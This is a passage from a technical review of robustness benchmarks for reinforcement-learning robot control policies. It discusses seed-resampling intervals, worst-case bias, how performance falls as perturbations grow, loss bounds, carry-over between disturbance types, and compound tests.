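1. Average the 20 episodes of each seed in each setting.
2. For each method and task, draw five seeds at random from the five available. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Use the same five in every setting of that task. A policy that is weak at 1.3 times nominal gravity is probably weak at 1.4 too, and separate draws would let such errors cancel out artificially.
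4. Recalculate the final comparison.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

For example, one group of three offline methods learns a generative model of the robot's dynamics and trains on the futures it produces. These methods score 9.8 points above the mean of six standard algorithms (interval 7.9 to 11.7). But all three build on IQL, and they score only 2.5 points above IQL itself (interval −0.3 to 4.9). Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from starting with a strong algorithm, and the remaining gain may be zero.

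These intervals are somewhat optimistic. Resampling only five seeds understates the standard error by about 11 per cent because the resampled values vary around the sample mean rather than the true mean. The tasks and levels also stay fixed, so the intervals cover new training runs on the same robots but not on a new robot.

Chen and colleagues test the final policy of each run, except for RFQI, an offline method. For RFQI, they follow its original developers and keep the best checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training). If the scores used to choose the checkpoint are noisy, the chosen one will have scored highest partly by luck, and reusing those scores as its result would overstate its performance.

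### The lowest of several noisy means

Worst-case scores are biased downward, and the bias grows with the number of environments. Suppose a policy performs equally well in K environments, and each estimated mean has normally distributed error with standard error s. The lowest estimate is then on average 1.03·s below the true value when K is 4, 1.54·s when K is 10, and 3.24·s when K is 1,000.

If a policy performs equally well in every environment and its returns have a standard deviation of 300 points between episodes, testing it at four levels with 20 episodes each makes its worst case look about 69 points too low. Testing it on a grid of 1,000 environments with five episodes each makes its worst case look about 435 points too low. Real policies perform better in some environments than in others, and the bias shrinks when one environment is clearly the worst. But the bias is larger for policies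 with more variable returns, so such a policy can rank below another even if its true worst case is better.

A tester can limit the problem by running the policy again in the environment that looked worst and reporting only the new episodes. The new estimate is unbiased for that environment, which may not be the true worst one. On average, the original estimate is therefore at or below the true worst case on the grid, and the new estimate is at or above it.

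It also matters whether the tester averages over seeds before or after taking the worst case. Suppose one seed produces a Hopper policy that scores 500 on slippery floors and 3,000 on rough ones, and another seed produces the reverse. Each policy has a worst case of 500, so the mean of the worst cases is 500, which is the worst-case score a user who deploys one trained policy should expect. If the tester averages over seeds first, both floors score 1,750, so the worst case is also 1,750. This is the training method's average on its hardest floor, but neither policy scores close to that on either floor. Zouitine and colleagues report the worst case as an average over seeds, which corresponds to taking each policy's worst case before averaging.

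These calculations cover only the environments on the grid. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) therefore reports a score over a set of perturbed configurations and, separately, the return against a new adversary trained to defeat the frozen policy.

### Safety results that return does not show

A robustness score computed from returns cannot capture anything the reward omits. Chen and colleagues show this with the simulated Franka arm that opens a drawer. They count an episode as successful if the drawer opens more than 30 centimetres, and as safe if a cost tied to the arm's joint limits stays below a budget of 20. They test 14 conditions outside the training ranges, with three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

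DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes. DR-PPO, which trains PPO with domain randomisation, never stayed within the cost budget. SPiDR-PPO also trains on randomised physics, but it has to respect the budget and adds a penalty where its predictions of the next state disagree. It stayed within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes. Ranking the methods by success alone would make them equal, although DR-PPO strained the arm's joints in every test.

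The safety comparison is unfair to DR-PPO, which was not trained to reduce the cost. Its violations may also have little to do with the changed physics. A policy that pushes its joints to their limits under nominal conditions would fail the same check at every level. A tester could measure how much the perturbations contribute by comparing the share of safe episodes at each level with the share under nominal conditions, just as for return.

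Results on the G1 humanoid support a similar warning, but the evidence is weaker. The two policies with the highest return survived the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when Chen and colleagues delayed their actions by 20 to 80 milliseconds. But the return was averaged over five conditions beyond the training ranges, only one of which was a delay. A policy that scored 100 in four of those conditions and 20 under delay would still average 84, so much of the contrast between return and survival may come from comparing different tests. When both were measured under delay alone, SPiDR-PPO had the highest return and the highest survival.

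## How performance falls as perturbations grow

Early tests of frozen policies often compared performance inside a training range with performance outside it. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built three versions of each of six simulated tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. One version had fixed physics, another drew its parameters from a moderate range, and the third drew them from beyond that range. Standard algorithms generalised better overall than EPOpt and RL², two methods designed to generalise. EPOpt trains on the worst episodes from a range of environments, and RL² uses memory to adapt.

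Robust training worked better in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019), which changed a standard algorithm to learn from the worst outcome over a set of simulators with different physics. The resulting policies outperformed the non-robust version on nine simulated tasks with perturbed physics. Later benchmarks test many more methods under the same conditions and measure how their advantage changes with the size of the perturbation.

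### The lead of robust methods at each level

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues compare 14 robust methods with six standard algorithms. Eight of the 20 train online and 12 train offline, and each is tested in 110 altered settings. With five training seeds and 20 episodes per seed in each setting, this makes 220,000 test episodes.

Average scores for both robust and standard methods fell from level 1 to level 4. The robust methods averaged higher at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

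The lead of robust methods can shrink even if they are no more fragile than standard ones. If the standard group fell from 60 to 30 points and the robust group from 70 to 35, the lead would halve although both groups kept half their score. Some of the lead at level 1 may also have existed under nominal physics, since a policy that walks better at normal gravity will probably also walk better at 1.1 times normal.

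Online training is also more common among the robust methods (six of 14, or 43 per cent) than among the standard algorithms (two of six, or 33 per cent), and the online and offline tests use partly different tasks. If online scores were 20 points higher on average, the larger share of online methods would alone give the robust group a lead of about two points.

### Gains over the base algorithm

It is fairer to compare each robust method with the standard algorithm it modifies, such as domain-randomized SAC with plain SAC. The table shows each method's gain over that algorithm and its gain over the average of all six standard algorithms, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

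| Family | Methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC-SAC | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3), three methods | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changed training environment | RARL-PPO, RARL-TRPO, DR-SAC | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6), two methods | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | RFQI, RORL, ATLA-IQL | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4), one method | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
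| Offline, changed data | RSC-IQL, RAMBO | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1), one method | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generative model | ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9), three methods | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The two gains differ partly because some base algorithms are much better than others. The difference between the two gains for the generative methods implies that IQL, their common base, scores about 7.3 points above the standard average. RSC-IQL, which rewrites recorded experience to remove misleading correlations, does not increase that lead.

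The columns also cover different methods. Among the offline methods with a changed learning rule, only ATLA-IQL has a matched base algorithm, so the higher figure in the first column does not include RFQI or RORL. ATLA-IQL, which trains against an adversary that alters the policy's observations, scores 3.8 points above IQL and about 11 above the standard average. Since the whole family averages only 2.9 points above the standard average, RFQI and RORL must together average about one point below it.

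Some of the 5.5-point gain over the base algorithm may come from longer training rather than robust training. ATLA and ATLA-SA, which build on PPO, trained for about five million steps, while PPO itself trained for two million. Chen and colleagues chose these step counts because the original ATLA study had used them, but they also report that PPO was still making meaningful progress in its second million steps. The comparison between DR-SAC and SAC does not have this problem, because both trained for one million steps.

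The family averages give little support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that methods aimed at dynamics shifts do best under such shifts. Changing the training environment raised scores by 9.6 points over the standard algorithms and changing the learning rule raised them by 9.5, with intervals more than four points wide. The choice of base algorithm may matter as much. SAC and other algorithms that reuse old experience generally scored higher on the three runners, while PPO and others that learn only from recent experience did better on the U-shaped maze and the racing car.

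### Results from Robust-Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise of 0.1 and 0.15 on either the actions or the observations. Using three training seeds, they compared policies exposed to the noise only during testing with policies also trained under it. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most for policies trained without it. The paper plots these returns but does not list their values.

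Command noise and observation noise of the same numerical size are not necessarily equally severe. Noise of 0.1 on a command is a tenth of the maximum command. On an observed joint angle, it is 5.7 degrees, which is large for a running robot, but on an observed joint speed of several radians per second, it is small.

In another experiment, they disturbed the actions of PPO policies on the four-legged Ant every 50 steps, at sizes of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and performance fell further with each increase in size. Changing the observations every 50 steps also reduced performance more than changing them every 100 steps.

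OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant. It also did worse on Hopper when the torso and foot changed length. OMPO trained under these changes, so these results don't measure how well a frozen policy handles them.

### Flat, gradual, sudden and lopsided curves

A flat curve shows that the tested change hardly affects performance, which may still be poor. In the armature test by Zhao and colleagues, uncorrected replay did about equally badly at every armature value. Increasing the joint friction made uncorrected replay substantially worse, but the correction layer kept tracking error from growing.

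The difference probably comes from the mechanics of the joints. Many robot arms use a controller that moves each joint towards its target with a torque equal to a stiffness K times the remaining error. Once this torque is smaller than the friction torque f, the joint can stop with an error of up to f/K, so more friction allows a larger error. Armature slows acceleration, but the joint still reaches its target, so it affects precise insertion less.

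*PiHand* (2026) tested policies for simulated hands that grasp and move objects. When the objects weighed four times as much as normal, a policy trained with prior knowledge of how hands and objects interact lost 11.7 per cent of its success rate. A policy with prior knowledge of hand movement alone lost 67.2 per cent, and one that explored without either kind of knowledge lost 52.8 per cent. These results come from a single training seed, so some of the difference between the policies may be due to chance.

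Two fingers that each press with force N can hold a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. Quadrupling an object's weight therefore quadruples the grip force needed, and a policy that squeezes too gently drops the object. Moving a parameter away from its nominal value can also make a task easier. Higher friction, for example, lets the same grip hold more weight, and it raised the success of all three policies.

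*Learning When to Act* (2026) found another lopsided effect in CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole. Its policies choose a command and the time until the next one, and a safety filter intervenes when necessary. At 0.7 times nominal mass, the average time between commands fell by 37 per cent to 0.201 seconds, and the filter's activation rate was 13.9 per cent. At 1.3 times nominal mass, the average time between commands was the same as at nominal mass. A lighter system accelerates more under the same force, so it can move further off course before the next command.

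The policies remained stable at both masses, so a test that recorded only failures would have shown no change. Similarly, when the researchers added external disturbances, every episode ended safely, but the filter intervened more often as the disturbances grew. Recording these interventions shows how much of the safety comes from the policy rather than the filter.

Performance collapsed most clearly in *GEM* (2026), which scaled the body masses of several simulated robots without retraining their policies. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal, all methods scored close to zero. The researchers consider this test uninformative because it does not distinguish the methods when the masses change and the robot is rewarded only at the goal. A robot that stops just short of the goal scores the same as one that falls at the start.

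A gradual average can also hide sudden failures. Suppose five training seeds produce five Hopper policies. Each scores 3,000 points up to its own limit and 300 beyond it, and the limits are 1.05, 1.15, 1.25, 1.35 and 1.45 times normal gravity. The average return is then:

| Gravity | Policies that have failed | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2,460 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 1,920 |
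| 1.3 | 3 | 1,380 |
| 1.4 | 4 | 840 |

Average performance falls linearly as perturbations grow, although no single policy weakens gradually. An engineer who deploys one of these policies needs to know how large a perturbation that policy can tolerate, so benchmark results should include the performance curve for each seed as well as the average.

### Feedback, motor limits and falls

Small perturbations often reduce returns only slightly because the policy's feedback corrects part of each error. If the frozen policy is the best possible one at nominal physics, its disadvantage against a specialist is zero there and cannot be negative for perturbations in either direction. If returns also change smoothly, the disadvantage grows roughly with the square of the perturbation at first. A disadvantage of 20 points at 1.1 times nominal gravity would become about 320 points at 1.4, because a perturbation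 four times as large produces a disadvantage about 16 times as large. The total loss can follow a different curve, since the altered task may itself be harder or easier.

Motor limits can make the decline steeper. Suppose a gait needs a peak command of 0.75, where 1 is the maximum, and the necessary torque is proportional to gravity. The motors reach their limit at 1/0.75 = 1.33 times nominal gravity, between levels 3 and 4 of the Hopper test, and can't produce enough torque beyond that point. Lower gravity creates no such limit, so the curve can bend sharply above nominal gravity while staying smooth below it.

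Falls have the largest effect because they end the episode. If Hopper has the same chance h of falling at every step, the expected number of steps in a 1,000-step episode is

(1 − (1 − h)^1000) / h

The table shows the effect for a robot that earns three points per step.

| Chance of falling per step | Expected steps | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 995 | 2,985 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 952 | 2,855 |
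| 1 in 1,000 | 632 | 1,897 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 |

Each row multiplies the risk by ten. The first increase lowers the return by 130 points, the second by 958 and the third by 1,597. A steady increase in risk can therefore look like a sudden collapse in return. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end when the robot falls over, so its return can decline more gradually even when it runs equally badly.

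### How much loss the theory allows

A standard bound limits how much discounted return a frozen policy can lose when the dynamics change. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so the discounted return is at most R_max/(1 − γ).

Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the old and new transition functions at any state and action. This distance is the greatest difference in the probability that they give to any set of next states. The bound is

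loss ≤ γ·ε·R_max / (1 − γ)²

It follows in three steps.

1. The value of the next state can vary by at most R_max/(1 − γ).
2. Moving a share ε of the probability from the best state to the worst therefore costs at most ε·R_max/(1 − γ), discounted by γ because it happens one step later.
3. This can happen at every step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies the result by 1/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 99 R_max out of a possible 100 R_max. It is therefore almost uninformative for a change that affects only one per cent of the probability at each step. For the bound to limit the loss to a tenth of the maximum, ε would have to be about 0.001.

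The bound is loose, but even an exact calculation can give a large loss. Suppose the nominal robot never falls and earns R_max at every step, while the altered robot has a one per cent chance per step of falling and never getting up. Its discounted return is

R_max / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3 R_max

so it loses almost half the maximum. Small changes in the dynamics can be very costly when their effects are permanent.

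The bound is even less useful for most simulator tests. MuJoCo computes a single exact next state, so even a tiny change in gravity produces a different one. The total variation distance between two different deterministic outcomes is 1, however close they are. With ε = 1, the bound is 99 times the largest possible loss.

The robust training method of Satheesh and colleagues has a related limitation. It defines its uncertainty set by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite between two different deterministic outcomes. Strictly, no finite uncertainty set of this kind around a deterministic simulator includes even a one per cent change in gravity. The method may still help under altered gravity, but experiments would have to show this because its formal guarantee does not cover such changes.

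Measuring the distance between the next states themselves avoids this problem. Herremans and colleagues use such a distance, based on optimal transport, for their planner's uncertainty set. If the next states differ by at most d, and the nominal value changes by at most L points per unit of distance between states, the loss is at most

γ·L·d / (1 − γ)

For L = 100, d = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this gives 9.9 points. However, L can be very large near a fall, where a slight difference in tilt may determine whether the robot collects hundreds more points.

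### Why some policies hold up longer

Domain randomization helps most directly when test conditions resemble training conditions. In *Learning When to Act*, training on masses up to 40 per cent above or below nominal removed the sensitivity to mass, with negligible loss of performance under nominal conditions. The tests varied mass by up to 30 per cent in each direction, which is within the training range.

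Chen and colleagues tested DR-SAC mostly outside its training range, which made the test harder. In the U-shaped maze, for example, it trained with dry friction of 0 to 7.5 newtons, and the mildest friction test used 10. Randomization can still help outside the training range if it discourages movements that work only at one value. A gait that lands safely at both 0.9 and 1.1 times normal gravity probably still works at 1.2.

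An entropy bonus encourages a similar margin by a different route. SAC maximises

reward + α × entropy

where entropy measures the randomness of the policy's commands and α sets the size of the bonus. For three normally distributed commands, doubling every standard deviation adds 3·ln 2, or about 2.08, to the entropy. With α = 0.2, this is worth 0.42 points per step, before any effect of the limits on the commands. SAC will therefore accept a gait that earns up to 0.42 points less per step if it tolerates twice as much random variation. During training, the policy also learns to recover from its own random commands.

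Chen and colleagues' experiments do not isolate this effect. Their SAC uses an automatically adjusted bonus and their PPO uses none, but on the runners SAC also has a larger network and reuses old experience. The margin covers only errors that motor commands can cause, not the full effect of a change in gravity.

Memory can help because altered physics affects the robot's motion. If a known command repeatedly produces less acceleration than usual, the motor is probably weak. If one step gives an estimate of motor strength with a typical error of 20 per cent, and the errors are independent, averaging over 100 steps reduces the error to 2 per cent, enough to distinguish 0.9 times nominal strength from 1.0. Hopper takes 100 steps in 0.8 seconds, so the policy may detect the weak motor before the robot falls.

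Memory is not enough without suitable training. ATLA-SA has a 100-step memory, but it was trained with altered observations and nominal physics. This training did not directly encourage it to estimate motor strength, although learning to correct persistent errors in general may still help. ATLA-SA also penalizes strong reactions to small changes in observation, so comparing it with ATLA does not isolate the effect of memory. The poor results of RL² in the study by Packer and colleagues also suggest that memory does not reliably produce robustness.

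### The cost under nominal conditions

Robust training can lower performance under nominal physics because it prepares the policy for conditions that do not occur there. In a hypothetical example, Hopper's push-off can suit only one level of gravity. The policy loses 80 points for every 0.01 of gravity above that level, because the robot stumbles, and 20 points for every 0.01 below it, because the robot wastes effort.

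| Push-off suited to | Return at 0.8 × gravity | At 1.0 | At 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 × gravity | 2,600 | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| 1.12 × gravity | 2,360 | 2,760 | 2,360 |

The second policy's return is 240 points lower than the first's at nominal gravity, but its worst-case return is 960 points higher. This tradeoff arises because stumbling lowers the return more than wasted effort does. If both errors lowered it equally, a push-off suited to nominal gravity would also give the best worst-case return, and robustness would not require a lower return at nominal gravity.

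Satheesh and colleagues found such a trade-off on Hopper. Policies trained with a small uncertainty set did well under nominal conditions but poorly under perturbations, while a large set produced overcautious policies. The training process may cause part of this trade-off, because a large set lowers an untrained policy's estimated future returns so much that learning can become slow or unstable.

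Reported returns under perturbation are 24.1 per cent higher on average with the gradually growing set than with the alternatives. These alternatives include non-robust training and robust training with fixed or preset schedules, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the gradual enlargement.

Their theory also shows that the guaranteed return falls as the uncertainty set grows, because a larger set contains every environment in the smaller one and may add a worse one. This holds even for a fixed policy, so a lower guarantee does not mean a lower nominal return.

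The planner of Herremans and colleagues lets an engineer set the amount of caution after training. On Hopper with an altered torso mass, performance was stable for uncertainty settings from 0.045 to 0.075 but fell at 0.12. More caution therefore improved robustness only up to a point, beyond which it lowered performance even under the altered physics it was meant to handle.

Some disturbances during training may help. Gu and colleagues found that PCRPO, a method for learning under safety constraints, performed better with noise than without it on Walker2d. They also suggest that noisy rewards during training may have improved PPO's later performance in an undisturbed HalfCheetah. With three training seeds, these gains could be due to chance, but they are a reason to measure whether a robust method performs worse in the undisturbed environment instead of assuming it does.

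## Which perturbations do most damage and whether robustness carries over

A policy that tolerates heavier gravity may still fall when its commands arrive late. Engineers therefore want to know which kind of perturbation does the most damage, and whether training against one kind also protects against others. A tester can check whether robustness carries over by running two policies under the same perturbation, but ranking perturbations by damage requires a way to compare a change in gravity with a delay.

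### Forces, sensor errors and the missing common unit

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) published an early ranking of disturbances in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained four algorithms to balance a pole on a cart without disturbances, then tested the policies with three kinds: an extra force on the cart (action), a force at the top of the pole (dynamics), and altered measurements of position and speed (observation). The policies tolerated action disturbances best, while the other two kinds destabilised them much sooner.

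The action and dynamics disturbances are both measured in newtons, but a newton disturbs the pole far more at its top than on the cart. For a uniform pole of mass m on a frictionless cart of mass M, a sideways force at the top changes the pole's angular acceleration by 2M/m + 1 times as much as the same force on the cart. If the cart is ten times as heavy as the pole, a common choice for this task, the factor is 21. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), a longer account of the study, shows example runs with random forces of 4 newtons on the cart and up to 1 newton on the pole. With a factor of 21, 4 newtons on the cart affects the pole's tilt only as much as 0.19 newtons at the top. Policies may therefore appear robust to action disturbances largely because forces on the cart tilt the pole so little.

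Observation errors are harder still to place on the same scale, because a value of 0.15 means 15 centimetres for the cart's position but 8.6 degrees for the pole's angle. How an error varies over time also affects which perturbations do most damage. Random noise did little harm, as did even a very large error that lasted only two steps. But the policies' scores quickly dropped to almost zero when the error rose and fell in a repeating wave.

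Glossop tuned the ranges by hand so that each ran from mild disturbances to ones that made the policies fail. Such ranges are useful for comparing algorithms, but not for establishing which kind of disturbance is worst. Suppose a policy loses 300 points for every 10 per cent reduction in motor strength and 200 points for every control step of delay. Weak motors do more damage if the tester chooses a 20 per cent reduction and one step of delay (600 points against 200), but delay does more damage if the tester chooses a 10 per cent reduction and two steps (400 against 300).

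Ranking perturbations by the damage they do is useful in practice when their sizes come from a particular machine in use. The damage from each kind is then the policy's average loss in performance over the sizes that the machine encounters, so an engineer can see which problem to fix first. Defining levels by their effect on a reference policy does not provide such a ranking, because every kind of perturbation then does equal damage to that policy at a given level.

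The study's comparison of algorithms does not depend on a common unit. RARL and RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries, did no better overall than standard PPO. Under random action noise, RAP ranks first in the paper but RARL ranks first in Glossop's account, which suggests that the gaps are too small to rank the methods.

The score can favour policies that fail early, because it averages over only the steps completed before failure. A policy that earns 0.9 per step for 20 steps and then drops the pole scores 0.9, while one that keeps the pole up for all 250 steps but off centre, earning 0.6 per step, scores 0.6. Glossop notes that failing quickly sometimes raised SAC's score.

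### Single disturbances on Hopper

Chen and colleagues ran a larger comparison of disturbance types on Hopper. They tested 22 settings on both online and offline methods, which they count as 44 configurations. Twenty settings disturb the trained policy, and the other two alter the reward signal during training. The table lists those twenty settings and the online method that performed best under each type.

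| Type | Settings | Leading method | Its stated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Gear at 0.8, gear falling to 0.8, gear cycling between 0.8 and 1.2, 60-newton pushes, random state errors | DR-SAC | Dynamics |
| Delay | Observation delays of 2–4, 4–8 and 8–16 ms, action delays of 8 ms and of 0 or 8 ms | DR-SAC | Dynamics |
| Observation | Three kinds of random noise, two strengths of an adversarial attack | ATLA-SA | Observations |
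| Action | Uniform noise, Gaussian noise, a constant offset, two adversarial rules | ATLA-SA | Observations |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not fully predict where it does best. Both leaders came first under the type of perturbation they were designed for, but each also led under another type. None of the robust methods in the library explicitly targets actions or delay, so a method designed for something else was likely to lead there. The target is also a poor guide to how much a method helps. RARL also targets dynamics, but neither of its two versions led under dynamics changes. The offline leaders differed by perturbation type.

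These results depend on what each category contains. Three of the five dynamics settings change the motor gear, which DR-SAC varied during training, and none changes gravity or mass. DR-SAC's lead under "dynamics" is therefore largely a lead under altered motor strength.

The observation category may favour ATLA-SA for two reasons. On Hopper, ATLA-SA trained against observation errors of up to 0.075, while the adversarial tests use 0.02 and 0.05. If these numbers are on the same scale, both attacks are weaker than the strongest it faced in training. The attack also requires a policy without memory, but ATLA-SA has a recurrent network. The paper does not explain how the attack handled that network's memory, and an attack that ignored it would probably be weaker against ATLA-SA than against its rivals.

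### How protection can carry over

Robustness to false observations can plausibly help with disturbed actions, because a policy that receives a false observation issues a wrong command. For a small observation error δ,

π(s + δ) ≈ π(s) + π′(s)·δ

where π′(s) is the change in command per unit change in observation. If this slope is 2, an observation error of 0.05 produces a command error of 0.10, the same size as the action noise in Chen and colleagues' tests. A policy that trains with false observations therefore also practises recovering from wrong commands. The reverse is less likely, since a policy that trains with action noise still receives correct observations and has no reason to learn to distrust them.

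DR-SAC may do well under delay for a similar reason, since training with weaker motors may teach the policy to cope with legs that arrive late. If a motor accelerates a leg from rest with constant torque, the time the leg needs to cover a given angle is proportional to 1/√gear. At 0.9 times nominal gear, a swing that normally takes 100 milliseconds takes about 105. The extra 5 milliseconds is similar to the average delay in the table, 6.6 milliseconds.

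There are alternatives to both explanations. ATLA-SA also has memory and longer training, and DR-SAC's lead may come partly from the strength of SAC. Chen and colleagues also compared methods with their base algorithms and found that online methods could improve a great deal under most types of disturbance, while most offline methods performed about the same as their base algorithms. They suggest that fixed datasets contain too few relevant experiences, and that offline methods can gain less because they are designed to avoid unfamiliar actions.

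A simple ratio would measure how far training on perturbation A protects against perturbation B:

carry-over = (score of the policy trained on A − score of the standard policy) / (score of the policy trained on B − score of the standard policy)

Suppose that in tests with delay, a standard policy scores 1,000, a policy trained with varied motor strength scores 1,400, and a policy trained with varied delay scores 1,800. Training on motor strength adds 400 points and training on delay adds 800, so training on motor strength gives half the benefit. This comparison doesn't need a common unit for motor strength and delay, because all the scores come from the same test. It does depend on how widely each quantity varied in training.

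The ratio fails if training on perturbation B does not improve performance under B. Glossop and colleagues found such a case when they trained and tested PPO and RAP with the same kind of random noise. Policies trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with observation noise reduced scores to nearly zero. Only training with noise on the pole helped, and only slightly, at high levels of test noise. Doubling the number of training steps did not help PPO, so too little training is an unlikely explanation.

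### From joint limits to body shape

The Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline RL method (DROCO) of Qiao and colleagues gives a more direct example of partial carry-over. DROCO learns from recordings of two versions of a robot, a target version, which the policy will control, and a source version with different physics. For each recorded step on the source robot, several learned models predict what the target robot would have done. The method then uses the least favourable prediction to lower its estimate of future return:

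estimate = r + γ·[V(s′) − β·(V(s′) − lowest V(s′ᵢ))]

Here V is the estimated return from a state, s′ is the recorded next state, the s′ᵢ are the predicted next states, and β sets how cautious the method is. If the recorded state is worth 100, the worst predicted state is worth 80 and β is 0.5, the method uses a value of 90. Steps recorded on the target robot keep their ordinary value.

For their main robustness test, Qiao and colleagues trained HalfCheetah policies with source data from a version with kinematic changes, which limit how far the joints turn. They then tested the policies under kinematic and body-shape changes, each at easy, medium and hard levels, and under an attack that replaces the next state with the least valuable one nearby. Their figures plot all the levels, and the text gives losses for the easy levels and the strongest attack. The table reduces each method's score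 on the unchanged robot by these losses. OTDF and IGDF are earlier methods for learning from both datasets.

| Method | Unchanged robot | Easy kinematic change | Easy body-shape change | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 54.4 (−19.3%) | 39.0 (−42.1%) | 41.9 (−37.9%) |
| OTDF | 79.6 | Below 39.8 (over −50%) | 29.9 (−62.4%) | 21.0 (−73.6%) |
| IGDF | 47.6 | Below 23.8 (over −50%) | 10.0 (−78.9%) | 7.6 (−84.0%) |

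OTDF scores higher on the unchanged robot, but in all three tests DROCO scores higher and keeps a larger share of its unperturbed score. Some of DROCO's robustness therefore extends to body-shape changes, which were absent from the source data.

Qiao and colleagues attribute DROCO's larger loss under body-shape changes to that absence. This is plausible, but "easy" isn't defined on a common scale for joint limits and body shapes, so the easy body-shape change may simply be harder than the easy joint limit. The explanation would be much stronger if policies trained on altered body shapes lost more under joint limits than under body-shape changes.

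DROCO already assumes an unfavourable next state when it learns from the source data, and the attack produces such a state. Because the attack is closer to DROCO's training than a new body shape is, a good result under attack is less surprising.

### Delay and weak motors together

Real robots often have several problems at once. Two changes that are harmless separately can together cause a fall if both reduce the same safety margin.

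Suppose a push sets an upright body tipping over. Gravity amplifies its tilt according to θ̈ = α·θ − u, where the motors can supply a corrective acceleration u of at most U. Let τ be the delay before the correction begins, and k the motor strength relative to nominal. Even an ideal controller can recover only if the push changes the tilting speed by less than

k·(U/√α)·e^(−√α·τ)

For a body whose weight is concentrated one metre above the ankle, α is about 9.8 per second squared. A delay of 80 milliseconds reduces the largest recoverable push to 78 per cent of its original size, because the body tips further before the correction starts. Motors at 80 per cent strength reduce it to 80 per cent. The delay and the weaker motors together reduce it to 62 per cent, so the body can recover from a push at 70 per cent of the original limit with either problem but not with both.

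A policy could show no loss when each problem is tested alone with that push, yet both problems together with the push would end the episode. Other combinations partly cancel. On Hopper, limbs at 1.17 times nominal mass do less harm when the gear is 1.14 times nominal than when it is 0.84 times, because the ratio of mass to motor strength is 1.03 in the first case and 1.39 in the second.

### Compound tests on Hopper and Pusher

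Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and RORL, which they call their strongest online and offline robust methods, under each type of disturbance alone and under all of them together. RORL trains offline and smooths its policy and return estimates so that small observation errors have less effect.

Dynamics changes caused the largest loss on both tasks. On Hopper, delays of one or two control steps reduced the score by about two thirds. On Pusher, moving the goal by 25 centimetres caused the second-largest loss, about a quarter of the score. Combining all the perturbation types did more damage than any single type, and both methods fell below half their nominal scores.

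The comparison tests dynamics changes more harshly than delay or sensor noise. On Hopper, "dynamics" combines pushes with altered friction, limb mass and motor gear, while "delay" is a single change. On Pusher, "dynamics" combines four physical parameters over very wide ranges, while the sensor noise is only an eighth of each reading's usual spread. Dynamics changes would probably do the most damage in such a test even if sensor problems affected a typical robot more.

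Including a policy designed for varied physics might also have changed the order. The stated target of both ATLA-SA and RORL is observation errors, and DR-SAC, which led under dynamics changes in the single-type tests, was not included. RORL is also a surprising choice as the strongest offline method, because it and RFQI together averaged about a point below the standard algorithms in the main comparison. RORL could still be the strongest if RFQI did very badly.

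The Hopper results cannot show whether the disturbances reinforce each other. If delay alone leaves a third of the score and dynamics changes alone leave even less, independent losses would multiply to leave less than a ninth. A combined score "below half" is therefore compatible with disturbances that reinforce each other, act independently or partly cancel. A better test would start with disturbance levels that each reduce the score by about 10 per cent. Independent losses would then leave 81 per cent, so a combined score of 40 per cent would clearly show reinforcement.

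### The combined challenges of 2020

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had come closer to that design in the Real-World RL suite. They chose easy settings at which their algorithms still performed almost perfectly, then applied them all at once. The perturbations included changed body parameters, delays, noise on actions and observations, sensors that froze or dropped out, and ten meaningless extra observations. The table shows mean returns for D4PG, one of the two algorithms they tested.

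| Combined level | Pole on a cart | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

With the other algorithm, DMPO, the humanoid's return fell from 788 to 1 at the easy level.

Many small losses can explain part of this decline without any interaction between the disturbances. Ten independent disturbances that each leave 95 per cent of the return would together leave about 60 per cent. D4PG kept 56 per cent on the pole task, 52 per cent on the walker and 79 per cent on the quadruped, not far from that figure. It kept only 11 per cent on the humanoid, so an interaction is much more likely there.

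Action and observation delays interact in this way, which makes the combined levels harsher than their labels suggest. The easy combined level delays each by three steps. The two delays add up, so the robot acts on information that is six steps old, as it would under the medium setting for either delay alone. At the medium combined level the total is 12 steps, more than the nine steps of the hard setting for a single delay.

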